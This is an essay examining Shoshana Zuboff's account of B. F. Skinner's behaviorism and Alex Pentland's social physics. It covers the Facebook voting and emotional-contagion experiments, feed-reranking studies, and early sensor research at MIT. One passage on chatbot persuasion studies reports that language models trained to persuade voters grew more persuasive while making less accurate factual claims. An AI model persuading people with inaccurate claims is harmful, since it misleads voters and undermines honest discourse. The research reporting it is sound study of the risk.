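# Shoshana Zuboff's critique of B. F. Skinner and of Alex Pentland's social physics

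## What Skinner proposed and how Zuboff reads him

Shoshana Zuboff is a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that the large technology companies have acquired a new kind of power over what people do. She traces the idea behind that power to B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), the Harvard psychologist who wanted to base the shaping of human behavior on science. As a Harvard graduate student, Zuboff spent hours debating him, and she writes that the conversations did little to change either one's views. She presents Alex Pentland, an MIT computer scientist who studies behavior with data from phones and wearable sensors, as the man who completes Skinner's work.

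Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for an economy that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behavior. To answer a query, a search company needs the words a user types, but not a record of where she was standing or how long she hesitated before she clicked. Zuboff calls such extra data behavioral surplus when a firm collects it and turns it into predictions for sale. The firm thereby gains what she calls instrumentarian power, which works by measuring and modifying behavior, without violence or any doctrine that people must believe. *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (Zuboff, 2022), a later restatement, describes the secret, large-scale extraction of human data as the foundation of the system.

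Breckenridge (2020) reviewed Zuboff's 2019 book and found many of its claims overblown. He read its core argument as a lament that Skinner had regained global influence unnoticed. If that reading is right, much of the book's argument depends on whether Zuboff interprets Skinner correctly.

### Skinner's case

People usually explain an action by the feeling that came just before it. We say, for example, that we spoke sharply to a friend because we felt angry. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) argued that this often mistakes sequence for cause. He gave the example of a child who will not eat a nutritious but unappetizing food. The parent makes sure there is nothing else to eat, and eventually the child eats it. The parent acted only on the food supply. We may say that deprivation made the child hungry and hunger made him eat, but nobody has explained how a mental state moves the muscles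 of the jaw. Radical behaviorism, Skinner's name for his position, looks for the causes of behavior in a person's environment and history rather than in an inner self or free will.

The laboratory work behind this view concerned operant conditioning, which changes how often an action occurs by controlling what follows it. A hungry pigeon in a box with a disk on the wall sooner or later pecks the disk, grain drops into a tray, and the bird begins to peck more often. The experimenter then chooses a schedule of reinforcement, the rule that determines which pecks bring grain. In a variable-interval schedule, a timer runs for periods that vary around an average, such as 20 seconds, then 95, then 65, and so on around an average of one minute, and the first peck after it runs out brings grain. The bird cannot tell when the timer has run out, so it pecks steadily for long stretches, although pecking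 faster brings little more grain. Ten pecks a minute bring about 55 rewards an hour, and sixty bring about 59. Another schedule, which slot machines also use to pay out, rewards a certain proportion of pecks, such as one in fifty on average. A bird that doubles its pecking then doubles its rewards, and pigeons on this schedule peck much faster.

The experimenter can choose the pattern of the pigeon's day without threatening it or explaining anything to it. Zuboff recalls a sign by the elevator to Skinner's laboratory that once read "God is a VI," where VI stands for variable interval.

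Skinner first imagined a society run on such principles in a novel, *Walden Two* (1948). Its founder, Frazier, shows visitors around a rural community of about a thousand people. A small board of Planners sets policy, and Managers run the farms, kitchens and schools. The members elect neither group, and nobody governs by force. Members work about four hours a day for labor credits, and unpleasant jobs earn more credits per hour. As part of their early training, small children receive a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, which shows even a single lick, and they may eat it later in the day if they haven't licked it before then. Frazier says that members nearly always do what they want. The Planners have seen to it that they want what is good for themselves and for the group.

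In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner argued that physics and biology alone cannot solve overpopulation and war, because human behavior causes them. He called for a technology of behavior, an applied science that would predict and shape conduct. The obstacle, he thought, was the belief in "autonomous man," an inner agent who originates his own actions. Skinner granted that the literature of freedom had helped people throw off control by pain and threat, but he thought it was wrong to define freedom as a feeling, since people controlled by reward may feel entirely free. He explained dignity as credit, and observed that we give less credit for behavior the more plainly we see what produced it. For example, a visibly coached performer earns less praise.

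Skinner angered his critics most by arguing that a culture should design its control of behavior on purpose and look at the results. He reasoned that something always controls what people do, so a parent or a government that declines to control behavior leaves control to other conditions rather than to the individual. He called the technology itself ethically neutral because a villain or a saint could use it.

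### Planck, Meyer and the Other-One

Zuboff's twelfth chapter traces this program back to the physicist Max Planck, who held that the laws of nature also govern human conduct. Planck supervised the doctorate of Max Meyer, a German psychologist who taught for three decades at the University of Missouri and published a textbook called *Psychology of the Other-One* in 1921. The Other-One is a person seen only from outside, as an organism that behaves. Meyer did not deny the soul, but he treated it as a private matter. He wrote that an act is free only in the sense that we do not know its particular causes, as with the weather or the outcome of a war. He expected this view to liberate people. The judges of the Inquisition and the witch trials had tortured people, he thought, because they believed they were dealing with souls, and a society that saw itself as a group of similar organisms would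 find its class divisions absurd.

According to Zuboff, Skinner adopted this viewpoint in full, including the doctrine that freedom is just ignorance of causes, so every advance in measurement reduces freedom. She remembers Richard Herrnstein, Skinner's student and later his colleague, telling her when she was twenty-three that a free act is merely one for which nobody can yet specify the "vortex of stimuli" that produced it.

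Zuboff also uses the idea of the Other-One to distinguish the power of technology firms from totalitarianism, with which critics often equate it. She argues that totalitarian rulers used terror to possess people from the inside, whereas instrumentarian power works by measuring and changing what people do, regardless of what they mean or believe. She contrasts George Orwell's *1984* with Skinner's *Walden Two*, published a year earlier. Orwell's interrogator O'Brien scorns mere obedience and wants to convert the heretic before killing him, and Winston Smith ends up loving Big Brother. Skinner's Frazier renounces force and asks only for "adequate behavioral engineering." In 1971, *Time* magazine saw Skinner's community as an Orwellian society, and the historian Lewis Mumford called it a "totalitarian utopia." Zuboff thinks this confusion is dangerous because people watching for Big Brother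 will miss a power that never threatens them. She calls the network of connected devices through which this power operates Big Other.

The contrast is sharper in Zuboff's chapter than in Skinner's novel. Frazier explains that the community trains envy and jealousy out of its children because these emotions are no longer useful, and he boasts of having arranged what people want, so he is hardly indifferent to their souls. He does rely on reward and early training where O'Brien relies on torture, and Zuboff is right that critics who called both books totalitarian blurred this difference.

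### How well the line of descent holds

The evidence that Planck influenced Meyer is weak. According to Geen (1990), in *Max Meyer and the Psychology Department at the University of Missouri*, Planck directed Meyer's dissertation on a theory of hearing jointly with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, whom Geen describes as Meyer's mentor. Zuboff doesn't mention Stumpf. To show Planck's influence on Meyer's view of behavior, she cites in a note an essay that Planck wrote in 1946, twenty-five years after Meyer's textbook, and she allows that Planck may have read Meyer. Because the essay came later, its resemblance to Meyer's work could as easily reflect Meyer's influence on Planck.

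Geen also reads the Other-One quite differently, as a whole person who is conscious, acts with will and lives among other such people. His lecture was a tribute to the forgotten founder of his department (he had bought Meyer's old house), and Meyer's remarks about freedom and the weather fit Zuboff's reading better than Geen's. But Geen also reports that Meyer's contributions to behavioral psychology went unnoticed, while John B. Watson, the better self-promoter, became known as the father of behaviorism. Meyer is therefore unlikely to have passed ideas on to others.

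Zuboff's answer is that Skinner rescued Meyer. She writes that Skinner singled out Meyer's 1921 textbook for special praise and treated it as a turning point. In the passage of *About Behaviorism* that she cites, Skinner gives Meyer a single clause, as "an early behaviorist" who supplied a phrase. Her other reference is to Skinner's reply in a 1967 debate with the philosopher Blanshard, *The Problem of Consciousness*, where he again borrows the phrase in passing. He doesn't mention the textbook or Planck in either place. In his own accounts of his formation, Skinner names Watson, Ivan Pavlov, Bertrand Russell and Ernst Mach, a physicist and philosopher whose views Planck had attacked in print.

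The clause about Meyer also appears in a section on methodological behaviorism, the policy of studying only what outsiders can observe. Skinner credits that policy with clearing away some old problems but faults its followers for admitting that mental events exist while refusing to consider them. Zuboff conflates this policy with his own view. She writes that Skinner's behaviorism was radical because it insisted on observed action stripped of everything subjective. But Skinner rejected that restriction, telling Blanshard that no major behaviorist had ever argued that science must limit itself to public events. In a 1945 essay, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation excerpts in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (2023), he said that the doctrine confining psychology to such events "was never good behaviorism." He considered a toothache a physical event inside the skin to which one person has special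 access, and near the end of his life Skinner (1989) still wrote that what we feel is a condition of our own body. He complained of such misreadings for decades, though *Radical behaviorism and the rest of psychology*, a sympathetic digest of his 1974 book, attributes them partly to his opaque prose and the excessive applications he proposed.

The same confusion leads Zuboff to misread Skinner's remark that technical advances may eventually solve "the problem of privacy." She takes it as a prediction that privacy norms will give way to technology. The remark comes from *Science and Human Behavior*, at the end of a chapter on private events such as toothaches and silent thoughts, and the problem he meant was that other people cannot observe these events. He was not predicting that people would stop expecting to be left alone. An instrument that could make silent thought public would also endanger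 privacy in the ordinary sense, however, and Skinner showed little worry about that.

Zuboff's summary of Skinner's view, that freedom is ignorance, has better support. In his first book, *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), Skinner wrote that people call the inner organism free when they suppose that no further investigation is possible. But the summary fits only free will. In 1971 he praised a different kind of freedom, freedom from punishment and threat, which a person can gain even as science advances.

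Zuboff also gets a few dates wrong. She dates *Science and Human Behavior* to 1951, but it appeared in 1953, the year she gives a few pages later. She says that Skinner spent nearly seven decades persuading the public, which would mean he began at about sixteen. She also describes a 1990 essay as written barely three years before his death, but he died in August 1990. None of these errors damages her argument, although the last one affects her reading of the essay as evidence of his mood in his last years.

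One part of Zuboff's reading does not depend on Planck or Meyer. Skinner agreed that Blanshard had paraphrased him correctly on the main point, which was that ideas, motives and feelings have no part in determining conduct. Blanshard inferred that, on this view, St. Francis's love for his fellows had no influence on how he treated them, and Hitler's hatred of the Jews contributed nothing to his orders. Skinner disputed the dualism in these examples, because he held that what we call feelings are bodily conditions with causes of their own. But on his view, a person who says "I did it because I wanted to" has still explained nothing, and somebody who controls her circumstances may know better than she does why she acted. Zuboff's moral complaint is based on this difference in knowledge between controller and controlled.

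### Chomsky's objection and countercontrol

The best-known attack on Skinner's social program is the linguist Noam Chomsky's "The Case Against B.F. Skinner," published in the *New York Review of Books* in December 1971. Chomsky argued that Skinner had no science to apply. Terms such as "reinforcement" have an exact meaning in experiments with pigeons, but when applied to politics or art they become loose substitutes for ordinary words like "want" and "enjoy." Chomsky also argued that the limits circumstances place on our freedom do not show that autonomous man is an illusion. Because Skinner condemned the totalitarian state for its deferred bad consequences, Chomsky asked him to consider a concentration camp run so smoothly that the inmates police one another and nobody needs punishing. He argued that Skinner's standards should make this camp an almost perfect world.

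Skinner had a partial answer to the charge of empty extrapolation. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he had called his account of language an exercise in interpretation, by which he meant showing how everyday facts could arise solely from principles already established in the laboratory. This is a legitimate method, and astronomers use it when they explain distant stars by terrestrial physics. But it does not by itself show that the principles are the right ones for a parliament or a marriage, and Zuboff agrees with Chomsky that Skinner had few grounds for extending them that far.

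Behaviorists answer the moral test in two ways. First, Skinner preferred reward to punishment throughout his career because he thought punishment works badly and provokes escape and revolt, so a camp that runs on the threat of death is the kind of control he wanted to abolish. Not every behaviorist agrees about punishment. John Staddon argued in *The Atlantic* in 1995 that it does not always abolish freedom. Second, behaviorists point to countercontrol, the power of the controlled to act back on the controller. A pigeon also shapes the experimenter's conduct, since he keeps the schedules that produce results. Workers strike, customers leave, and voters turn governments out. Skinner thought the main problem of political design was to arrange such consequences for controllers, and he observed that prisoners, small children and the very old suffer abuse because they can impose few consequences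 on the people who control them.

This reply helps Skinner more than it helps the companies. People cannot easily counter control they do not notice, and Zuboff says instrumentarian power is designed to bypass awareness. Skinner himself warned that control by reward tends not to provoke resistance, even when it harms people later. A behaviorist who took countercontrol seriously could accept much of Zuboff's diagnosis without accepting any of her history.

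Zuboff's agreement with Chomsky raises a problem, because if Skinner's science is empty, it is hard to see why firms that apply it should frighten anyone. Downes, commenting on a discussion of Zuboff's book, asked whether behaviorism is wrong because it does not work, or because it does work and is unethical. Zuboff's answer draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the trouble with theories of behaviorism was not that they were wrong but "that they could become true." On this view, people are not Skinner's organisms by nature, but a sufficiently thorough apparatus might make them live as if they were. This answer is consistent, but it makes her case an empirical claim about how far anyone can now shape behavior.

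No behavior analyst appears to have answered Zuboff directly. The closest reply is *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* (Culture Digitally, 2020), an essay from the social study of technology directed at her twelfth chapter. It traces today's engineers to the cognitive scientists who displaced behaviorism after the Second World War and treated the mind as an information processor. Designers of recommendation systems draw on behavioral economics more than on Skinner, and many think of themselves as "choice architects" who help users do what they already want to do. The essay's ethnographic evidence comes from designers of music services and online courses. By contrast, a review in boundary 2 observes that Zuboff tends to focus on chief executives and reads their pronouncements as signs of behaviorism's legacy.

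Rewards at unpredictable moments have the same effect whether their designer has read Skinner or the economists. Culture Digitally concedes that Nir Eyal's manual *Hooked* takes its "variable rewards" from Skinner. It also makes an exception for Las Vegas, where the anthropologist Natasha Schüll found slot-machine designers whose only aim was to hook the player. Zuboff credits Skinner with foreseeing those machines. In 1953 he explained how to "improve" a gambling device by paying out at variable intervals, but only when the customer plays very fast. He put "improve" in quotation marks himself and added that he was speaking from the proprietor's point of view. In *Agents versus Agency*, Watters likewise distinguishes between Skinner, who imagined using conditioning to build a better world, and the firms, which use it to make money.

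## Zuboff's argument that machine learning carries out Skinner's program

Skinner lacked the instruments that his technology of behavior required, as he acknowledged in his novel *Walden Two*. Frazier, the founder of the novel's community, compares behavior to the weather, saying that there are often too many factors to measure accurately and that nobody could do the mathematics even with the measurements. In chapters 10 and 13 of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff argues that both obstacles are gone. Phones, cars and household devices now record what people do. Machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past cases and use them to predict new ones, does the mathematics. The companies that own this equipment profit when behavior becomes more predictable, so they have a reason to modify it as well as watch it, but not to care what it means to the person. She concludes that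 a technology of behavior now exists and that private companies own it.

Zuboff bases the step from prediction to modification partly on the work of the Google economist Hal Varian, who warned that data alone show correlation and that finding causes takes experiments. A company may know that people who pass a café at noon often go in. To learn what makes them go in, it has to run an experiment, such as sending half of them a coupon. It can then sell café visits instead of forecasts. Zuboff calls this stage "economies of action" and says that companies pursue it because they can best predict behavior they have already steered.

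Zuboff calls the whole network of devices "Big Other." It records behavior, analyzes it and acts on it. One engineer told her that a sensor can also be an actuator, meaning that a device that detects something can also respond to it. She uses the term "radical indifference" for the way the network registers behavior but ignores what that behavior means to the person. She writes that Big Other does not care what we think, feel or do as long as it can collect the data. The words "or do" seem to conflict with her commercial argument, since a company that has sold visits to a café needs people to go there. She presumably means that a platform has no preference among actions until a customer pays for one.

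Zuboff relies on Arendt's remark that behaviorism could become true. The remark comes from a passage in *The Human Condition* (1958) about a society of jobholders who give up their individuality and settle into a "tranquilized" routine. Arendt blamed the modern organization of labor and did not discuss companies that trade in predictions, so Zuboff still has to show that the technology companies are making behaviorism come true.

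### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Zuboff sorts the companies' methods into three techniques. Tuning means adjusting cues or choices at a chosen moment. Her example is a drugstore chain whose chief data scientist designs automatic nudges toward behavior the company favors. The scientist told her that moving even 5 percent of people means making them do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. Herding removes the alternatives, as when a remote command shuts down a car's engine and the driver has to get out. Conditioning is Skinner's own method. Zuboff found it at an education company whose chief data scientist rewards selected behaviors with "data pellets" and tests how profitable each behavior is.

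The game Pokémon Go, which began inside Google, combined all three in the summer of 2016. Players walked around streets to catch virtual creatures on their phones, and the game rewarded them with points and candies. The owner of a pizza bar in Queens paid about $10 for virtual lures that drew creatures to his premises. His food and drink sales rose 30 percent over a weekend and were later reportedly 70 percent above average. This is Zuboff's clearest case of a company directing people's physical movements for a third party's profit. The effect faded quickly, however. In August, Bloomberg reported that the game's daily users had fallen from about 45 million to about 30 million.

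Conditioning starts when something follows a behavior and makes it more likely to happen again. Machine learning prediction does not do this by itself, since estimating how likely someone is to click on a shoe advertisement does not change that person. Social media feeds do supply such consequences, because most posts are dull, an occasional one delights, and the user cannot tell which swipe will bring it up. But locking someone's car is not conditioning, and a nudge differs from a reinforcer because it acts before the behavior rather than after it. Skinner did study cues that come before behavior, though he thought they got their power from the rewards that had followed the behavior in the past.

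A/B testing is closer to Skinner's method than prediction is. A company shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and keeps the one that produces more of the behavior it wants, without needing a theory of what the users were thinking. Varian says that Google runs thousands of these tests. Skinner, however, followed individual animals through many sessions until he could produce a behavior at will. An A/B test compares group averages, and a company can shift an average without gaining control over any particular person.

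### What the Facebook experiments found

Zuboff's main scientific evidence that companies can shape behavior at scale comes from two experiments on Facebook users. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) describes the first, which took place on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million American adults saw a message at the top of their news feeds that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and up to six pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 others saw the same message without the pictures, and a control group of similar size saw no message.

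About 20 percent of those who saw their friends' faces clicked the button, compared with 18 percent of those who saw the message alone. The researchers matched several million users to public voting records to find out who had really voted. The message without faces made no difference to turnout. The researchers estimated that the message with faces directly led 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it.

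The direct effect was tiny, at one extra voter for every thousand people who saw the message (60,000 out of 60 million). With friends included, the total of 340,000 comes to about one vote for every 180 recipients, or an average of 780 in each of the country's 435 congressional districts. This did not tilt the election toward either party, because Facebook showed the message to nearly every adult who logged in. To tilt a race, it would have had to choose who saw the message. If it had shown the message only to 100,000 supporters of one party in a single district, the same rates would give about 100 extra votes directly and about 470 through friends, not all of whom would support the same candidate. A few hundred votes can decide only a very close race.

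Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the other experiment in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran it on 689,003 users, withholding some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Zuboff writes that one group saw mostly positive messages and the other mostly negative ones, which makes the manipulation sound stronger than it was. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Participants wrote some 122 million words that week, or about 177 each, so at that rate an average user would take more than five weeks to write one fewer positive word.

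Counting words also does not show how anybody felt, as Zuboff acknowledges. She calls the contagion effect "measurable, if weak," but writes that the results left "no doubt" that Facebook's subliminal cues had reached into the daily lives of hundreds of thousands of people. In the FEPS interview *Resisting surveillance*, she also describes the voting study as a test of subliminal cues. A banner that asks people to vote is not subliminal. The word fits the contagion experiment better, since nobody could notice a missing post.

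Zuboff thinks the experiments worked because Facebook exploited its users' empathy and their wish to be like their friends. Skinner would have rejected this explanation because it treats motives as the causes of actions. If Zuboff is right about empathy, the experiments show that a company can influence people at scale, but they don't support behaviorism.

The experiments do support her complaint about secrecy. Users in the 2014 study did not know they were taking part, and the journal later published an expression of concern about consent. The study's editor said Facebook had argued that it adjusted people's feeds all the time anyway. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the company's data science group had run more than 1,000 experiments since 2007, with few limits. Outsiders know the results of only a few, so they cannot rule out larger effects.

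### Newer evidence on feeds and chatbots

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, some participants saw less content expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Their feelings toward the other party warmed or cooled, respectively, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in affective polarization in the United States.

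For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions on several political questions more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. This may help explain why an earlier study conducted with Meta, published in 2023, found no detectable change in polarization after users spent three months without the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram.

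These results strengthen Zuboff's case. A company can alter its users' political attitudes by changing the order of posts, without the users noticing why, and the change may outlast the intervention. But the average shifts are modest, far short of the "guaranteed outcomes" she says the companies want.

Conversation with an AI system can influence people more. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points.

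These effects are large for politics, but the chatbots produced them differently from how Zuboff describes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports tests of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. Tailoring the argument to personal data added less than one percentage point.

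If that holds generally, the most persuasive machines so far need little of the behavioral surplus on which her theory depends, and they persuade by giving people reasons, some of them false. A smaller study, Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), found that personal data helped more. In it, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters only when it was given facts such as its opponent's age and politics. The larger study deserves more weight on this point, though neither tested a system with years of data on a person's behavior.

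### Sales claims, monopoly and ordinary capitalism

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff believes the companies' advertising about themselves. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argued that claims of near-total influence come largely from firms selling influence, and that most targeted advertising works by finding people who already want something. Few people are shopping for a refrigerator at any given moment, so a company that can identify them can sell a valuable service without changing anybody's mind. He argues that the companies' power comes instead from monopoly, since they bought their rivals and people who dislike them have few alternatives. *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) still presents him as a critic who wants people angry about tech monopoly but not blindly terrified of AI.

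Much of chapter 10 is open to this objection. Its boldest statements about control come from people who build or sell the systems, including a developer who imagines a refrigerator that locks itself when its owner shouldn't be eating. Zuboff also relies on a confidential 2017 document in which Facebook told Australian advertisers that it could detect when young people felt "stressed" or "useless." Facebook denied the practices, and a former product manager accused the company of lying. The document is good evidence of what Facebook was willing to offer advertisers, but it was a sales pitch and doesn't show that the targeting worked.

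Zuboff said on Democracy Now! in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, had redirected the everyday methods of surveillance capitalism slightly toward politics. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known techniques, and that some of its staff had doubted its public claims. Lucas writes in *Capitalismo de vigilancia* that Barack Obama's campaigns were the first to use data-heavy targeting to great advantage, and that the technology giants became a real concern for the ruling class with the political upheavals of 2016.

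Independent measurements of advertising mostly support Doctorow. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that 99.5 percent of the traffic still arrived through unpaid links. eBay had been paying for correct predictions about people who would have visited anyway. Matz and colleagues (2017) found a larger effect when they matched beauty advertisements to people's personalities, which they inferred from Facebook likes. People who saw a matching advertisement were about one and a half times as likely to buy. But the campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Other researchers also objected that the versions were not assigned purely at random, because Facebook's delivery system influenced who saw which one.

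Evgeny Morozov, who writes on the politics of technology, disputes Zuboff's theory more than her account of the companies' techniques. In *Capitalism's new clothes*, a review for *The Baffler*, Morozov (2019) accused her of circular reasoning. She says companies extract data because surveillance capitalism demands it, then treats the extraction as proof that surveillance capitalism exists. He argued that it is simpler to see them as capitalist firms, which seek profit and market power by any available means. On his account, ending surveillance could leave their power largely intact.

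Zuboff anticipated part of this. She grants that capitalists have always preferred people who work and consume to their advantage, and gives subprime lenders and airlines as examples. But she thinks it would be dangerous to see today's companies as "more of the same," because modifying behavior now drives their growth and no earlier firm had a global apparatus for doing it. This is a good answer on scale, but it does not show that the growth comes from modifying behavior. eBay's experience suggests that much of the growth may come from charging advertisers for customers who would have arrived anyway.

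Zuboff gives a better answer in a later essay, *Caveat Usor*. The essay defines epistemic inequality as unequal access to learning, imposed by hidden systems of data collection and analysis, and describes a growing gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. Someone who reads your letters wrongs you even if he never influences you. This version of her argument holds however small the measured effects are. It is also compatible with Doctorow's point about monopoly, since a dominant company can impose the inequality on people who have no alternative. But the argument no longer requires a working technology of behavior, so in making it she gives up the strongest part of her claim about Skinner.

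### Whether the systems ignore inner life

The idea of radical indifference fits poorly with Zuboff's ninth chapter. There she describes companies that measure voices, faces and word choice to infer personality and emotion, and she protests that machines now decide the meaning of her breath and the hitch in her voice. In Chapter 13, she describes power concerned only with measurable behavior. She reconciles the two by saying that the companies treat personality and emotion as further kinds of observable behavior, valuable because they predict well.

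This is consistent, but it requires a narrower sense of "indifference." An advertiser that targets teenagers when they feel useless pays close attention to their inner lives but is indifferent to whether they are better off afterward. That is a serious moral charge, perhaps worse than failing to notice feelings at all.

The companies also differ from Skinner, who looked for causes in the environment and not in moods or traits. A program that sorts users into introverts and extraverts and picks an advertisement for each uses the inferred trait as an explanation, without tracing the trait's history. In this respect such systems resemble the psychology Skinner opposed.

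### AI and "totalitarians-for-profit"

Zuboff applies the same basic argument to current AI. The headline of her December 2025 interview with *El País* described AI as surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand. That description fits how companies have built language models, by taking enormous amounts of human writing as raw material, but it fits less well with how they make money from them. A company that charges for a chatbot's work on a spreadsheet does not need to predict or change what the customer does next, although one that sells advertising inside the conversation has the motive she describes.

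In *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, an essay for the same newspaper, Zuboff (2026) blames a group of corporate power brokers for the collapse of democracy around the world. She says their algorithms trap citizens in information overload and misinformation. She now calls not only for regulation but for an end to practices that do unacceptable harm to people, as child labor and slavery were ended. Misinformation works on people's beliefs, whereas the power she described in 2019 does not depend on what they believe. She could answer that the companies do not care which falsehoods spread as long as people keep scrolling, which would again be radical indifference, this time toward truth.

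The essay's full headline calls the companies' leaders "totalitarians-for-profit." In 2019 Zuboff had warned readers against equating the companies' power with totalitarianism, and others still distinguish the two. *Zuboff's Dystopia* (Blue Labyrinths, 2026) calls Arendt's totalitarianism, which consists of political oppression, the opposite of Zuboff's dystopia of numbing and lost agency.

Zuboff's political language has always been strong. *El dinero te vigila* (Estefania, 2020) notes that Zuboff's book borrows Arendt's idea of tyranny, the rule of one over subjects who are all equally powerless, and distinguishes it from totalitarianism, with its camps and gulags. In 2022 Zuboff described surveillance capitalism and democracy as locked in a "death match," and in a commentary after the 2024 elections she called the internet a "surveillance prison" with no guards and no guns.

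The words "for profit" preserve part of Zuboff's earlier distinction, since in 2019 she assigned total possession to the totalitarian state and total certainty to the market. The rest of the distinction is hard to keep, because her book treated terror and the remaking of souls as the marks of totalitarianism, and a company that wants clicks needs neither.

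## Pentland's social physics and the experiments behind it

Skinner could record every peck because his pigeons lived in boxes, but researchers who study people in ordinary life have mostly had to ask them what they did. In *Society's Nervous System*, Pentland (2011) argued that the science of modeling human behavior was still in its infancy because it relied on censuses, polls and focus groups. Researchers can observe people more closely in a laboratory, for example by filming a team and coding what its members do. But Chaffin, Heidl and colleagues (2016) point out that this takes a lot of work and usually limits a study to short sessions.

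Pentland wanted data on everyday life as detailed as a laboratory's, recorded over weeks or months. He hoped to use it to build social physics, a quantitative theory of how ideas and habits spread between people. The philosopher Auguste Comte had coined the name in the early 1800s for a similar project, but he had no comparable data. In *Social Physics* (2014), Pentland aims for "a causal theory of social structure" that can be expressed mathematically.

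### The sociometer and the badge

*The Sociometer* (Choudhury and Pentland, 2002) introduced a wearable device for measuring face-to-face contact. It sat on the shoulder and contained a microphone, motion sensors and an infrared transmitter and receiver. The infrared signal reached about six feet in front of the wearer, so two devices detected each other only when their wearers were roughly face to face. For *Sensing and Modeling Human Networks using the Sociometer* (2003), eight members of one MIT research group wore the device for ten days, and then 23 people from four groups wore it for eleven days.

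The infrared signal came in bursts because people turn and shift as they talk. The researchers labeled six hours of data by hand and used them to train a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen condition (here, whether two people were still in the same encounter) from noisy readings. Another model identified when the wearer was speaking.

The researchers then worked out who was talking to whom from the timing of speech alone. Two people who each speak half the time will, by chance, both be speaking about a quarter of the time if they are in separate conversations, but they will rarely overlap if they are taking turns with each other. Mutual information, which measures how much one person's speech or silence reveals about the other's, rises sharply when the two are in conversation.

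The method detected conversations with 63.5 percent accuracy overall, and 87.5 percent for those lasting at least a minute. These figures come from only four people, who each labeled two days of their own data. The wearers' memories were also unreliable. When the researchers asked them each day to list their conversations, both parties acknowledged a conversation only 54 percent of the time and agreed on the number of conversations only 29 percent of the time. These discrepancies are good evidence for Pentland's complaint about surveys.

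A later version, the sociometric badge, hung from the neck. It added Bluetooth and recorded features of the voice, such as pitch and volume, but not the words. In *Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes*, a doctoral thesis that Pentland supervised, Waber (2011) cites the earlier work for a detection rate of about 87 percent but leaves out the one-minute condition. Much of the talk in an office lasts less than a minute, so the badges may have detected less than 87 percent of it.

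### A hundred phones at MIT

Phones allowed Pentland to study more people without building special hardware. He and his student Nathan Eagle used the term "reality mining" to mean inferring patterns of behavior and relationships from data gathered by phones and wearable sensors. For *Reality mining* (Eagle and Pentland, 2005), they gave Nokia 6600 phones to 75 people at the MIT Media Laboratory and 25 incoming students at the business school next door. Over nine months, the phones logged calls, nearby cell towers, application use and, every five minutes, any Bluetooth devices within about ten meters. The phones did not record the content of calls or messages. All participants had consented.

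With a month of training data, Eagle and Pentland could typically use a hidden Markov model to identify whether a person was at home, at work or elsewhere with more than 95 percent accuracy, which is easy for people with regular schedules. They could also predict whether someone would meet a particular person within the hour with up to 90 percent accuracy, but only for those whose routines varied least. They measured this variation as entropy. A completely random week would score about 60, while Media Lab staff averaged 29 and first-year undergraduates 47.

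In their best-known result, they identified colleagues and friends with over 90 percent accuracy across 2,000 possible pairs of people. But among 60 participants who worked together at the Media Lab, only 75 of the 1,770 possible pairs were friends, so guessing that no pair were friends would have been right about 96 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure covers colleagues as well as friends, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but accuracy alone does not show how many friendships the model found.

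Proximity does reveal something about friendship, especially when researchers know the time and place. On average, friends spent 72 minutes a day near each other, compared with 9.5 minutes for other pairs. The gap was proportionally much wider on Saturday nights, when friends averaged 7.3 minutes a week and other pairs 0.2.

Eagle and Pentland acknowledged weaknesses in their data. Bluetooth passes through some walls, and people leave their phones on their desks. The Bluetooth records correlated well (0.78) with the contacts reported by about 40 senior students, but did not match the reports of incoming students. Eagle and Pentland also warned that people at a university may not be typical. *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (2018) later reused part of the dataset and gave each possible acquaintance a probability, which suits such evidence better than a yes or no.

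*Network Structure Inference, A Survey* (2016) describes reality mining as the first large dataset of its kind and lists later ones from other researchers, with up to 1,000 participants. Phone companies' records cover far more people. *Social Physics* (2018), a review that shares its title with Pentland's book, describes a network of 4.6 million callers in one European country. But call records contain little about who the callers are or what else they do.

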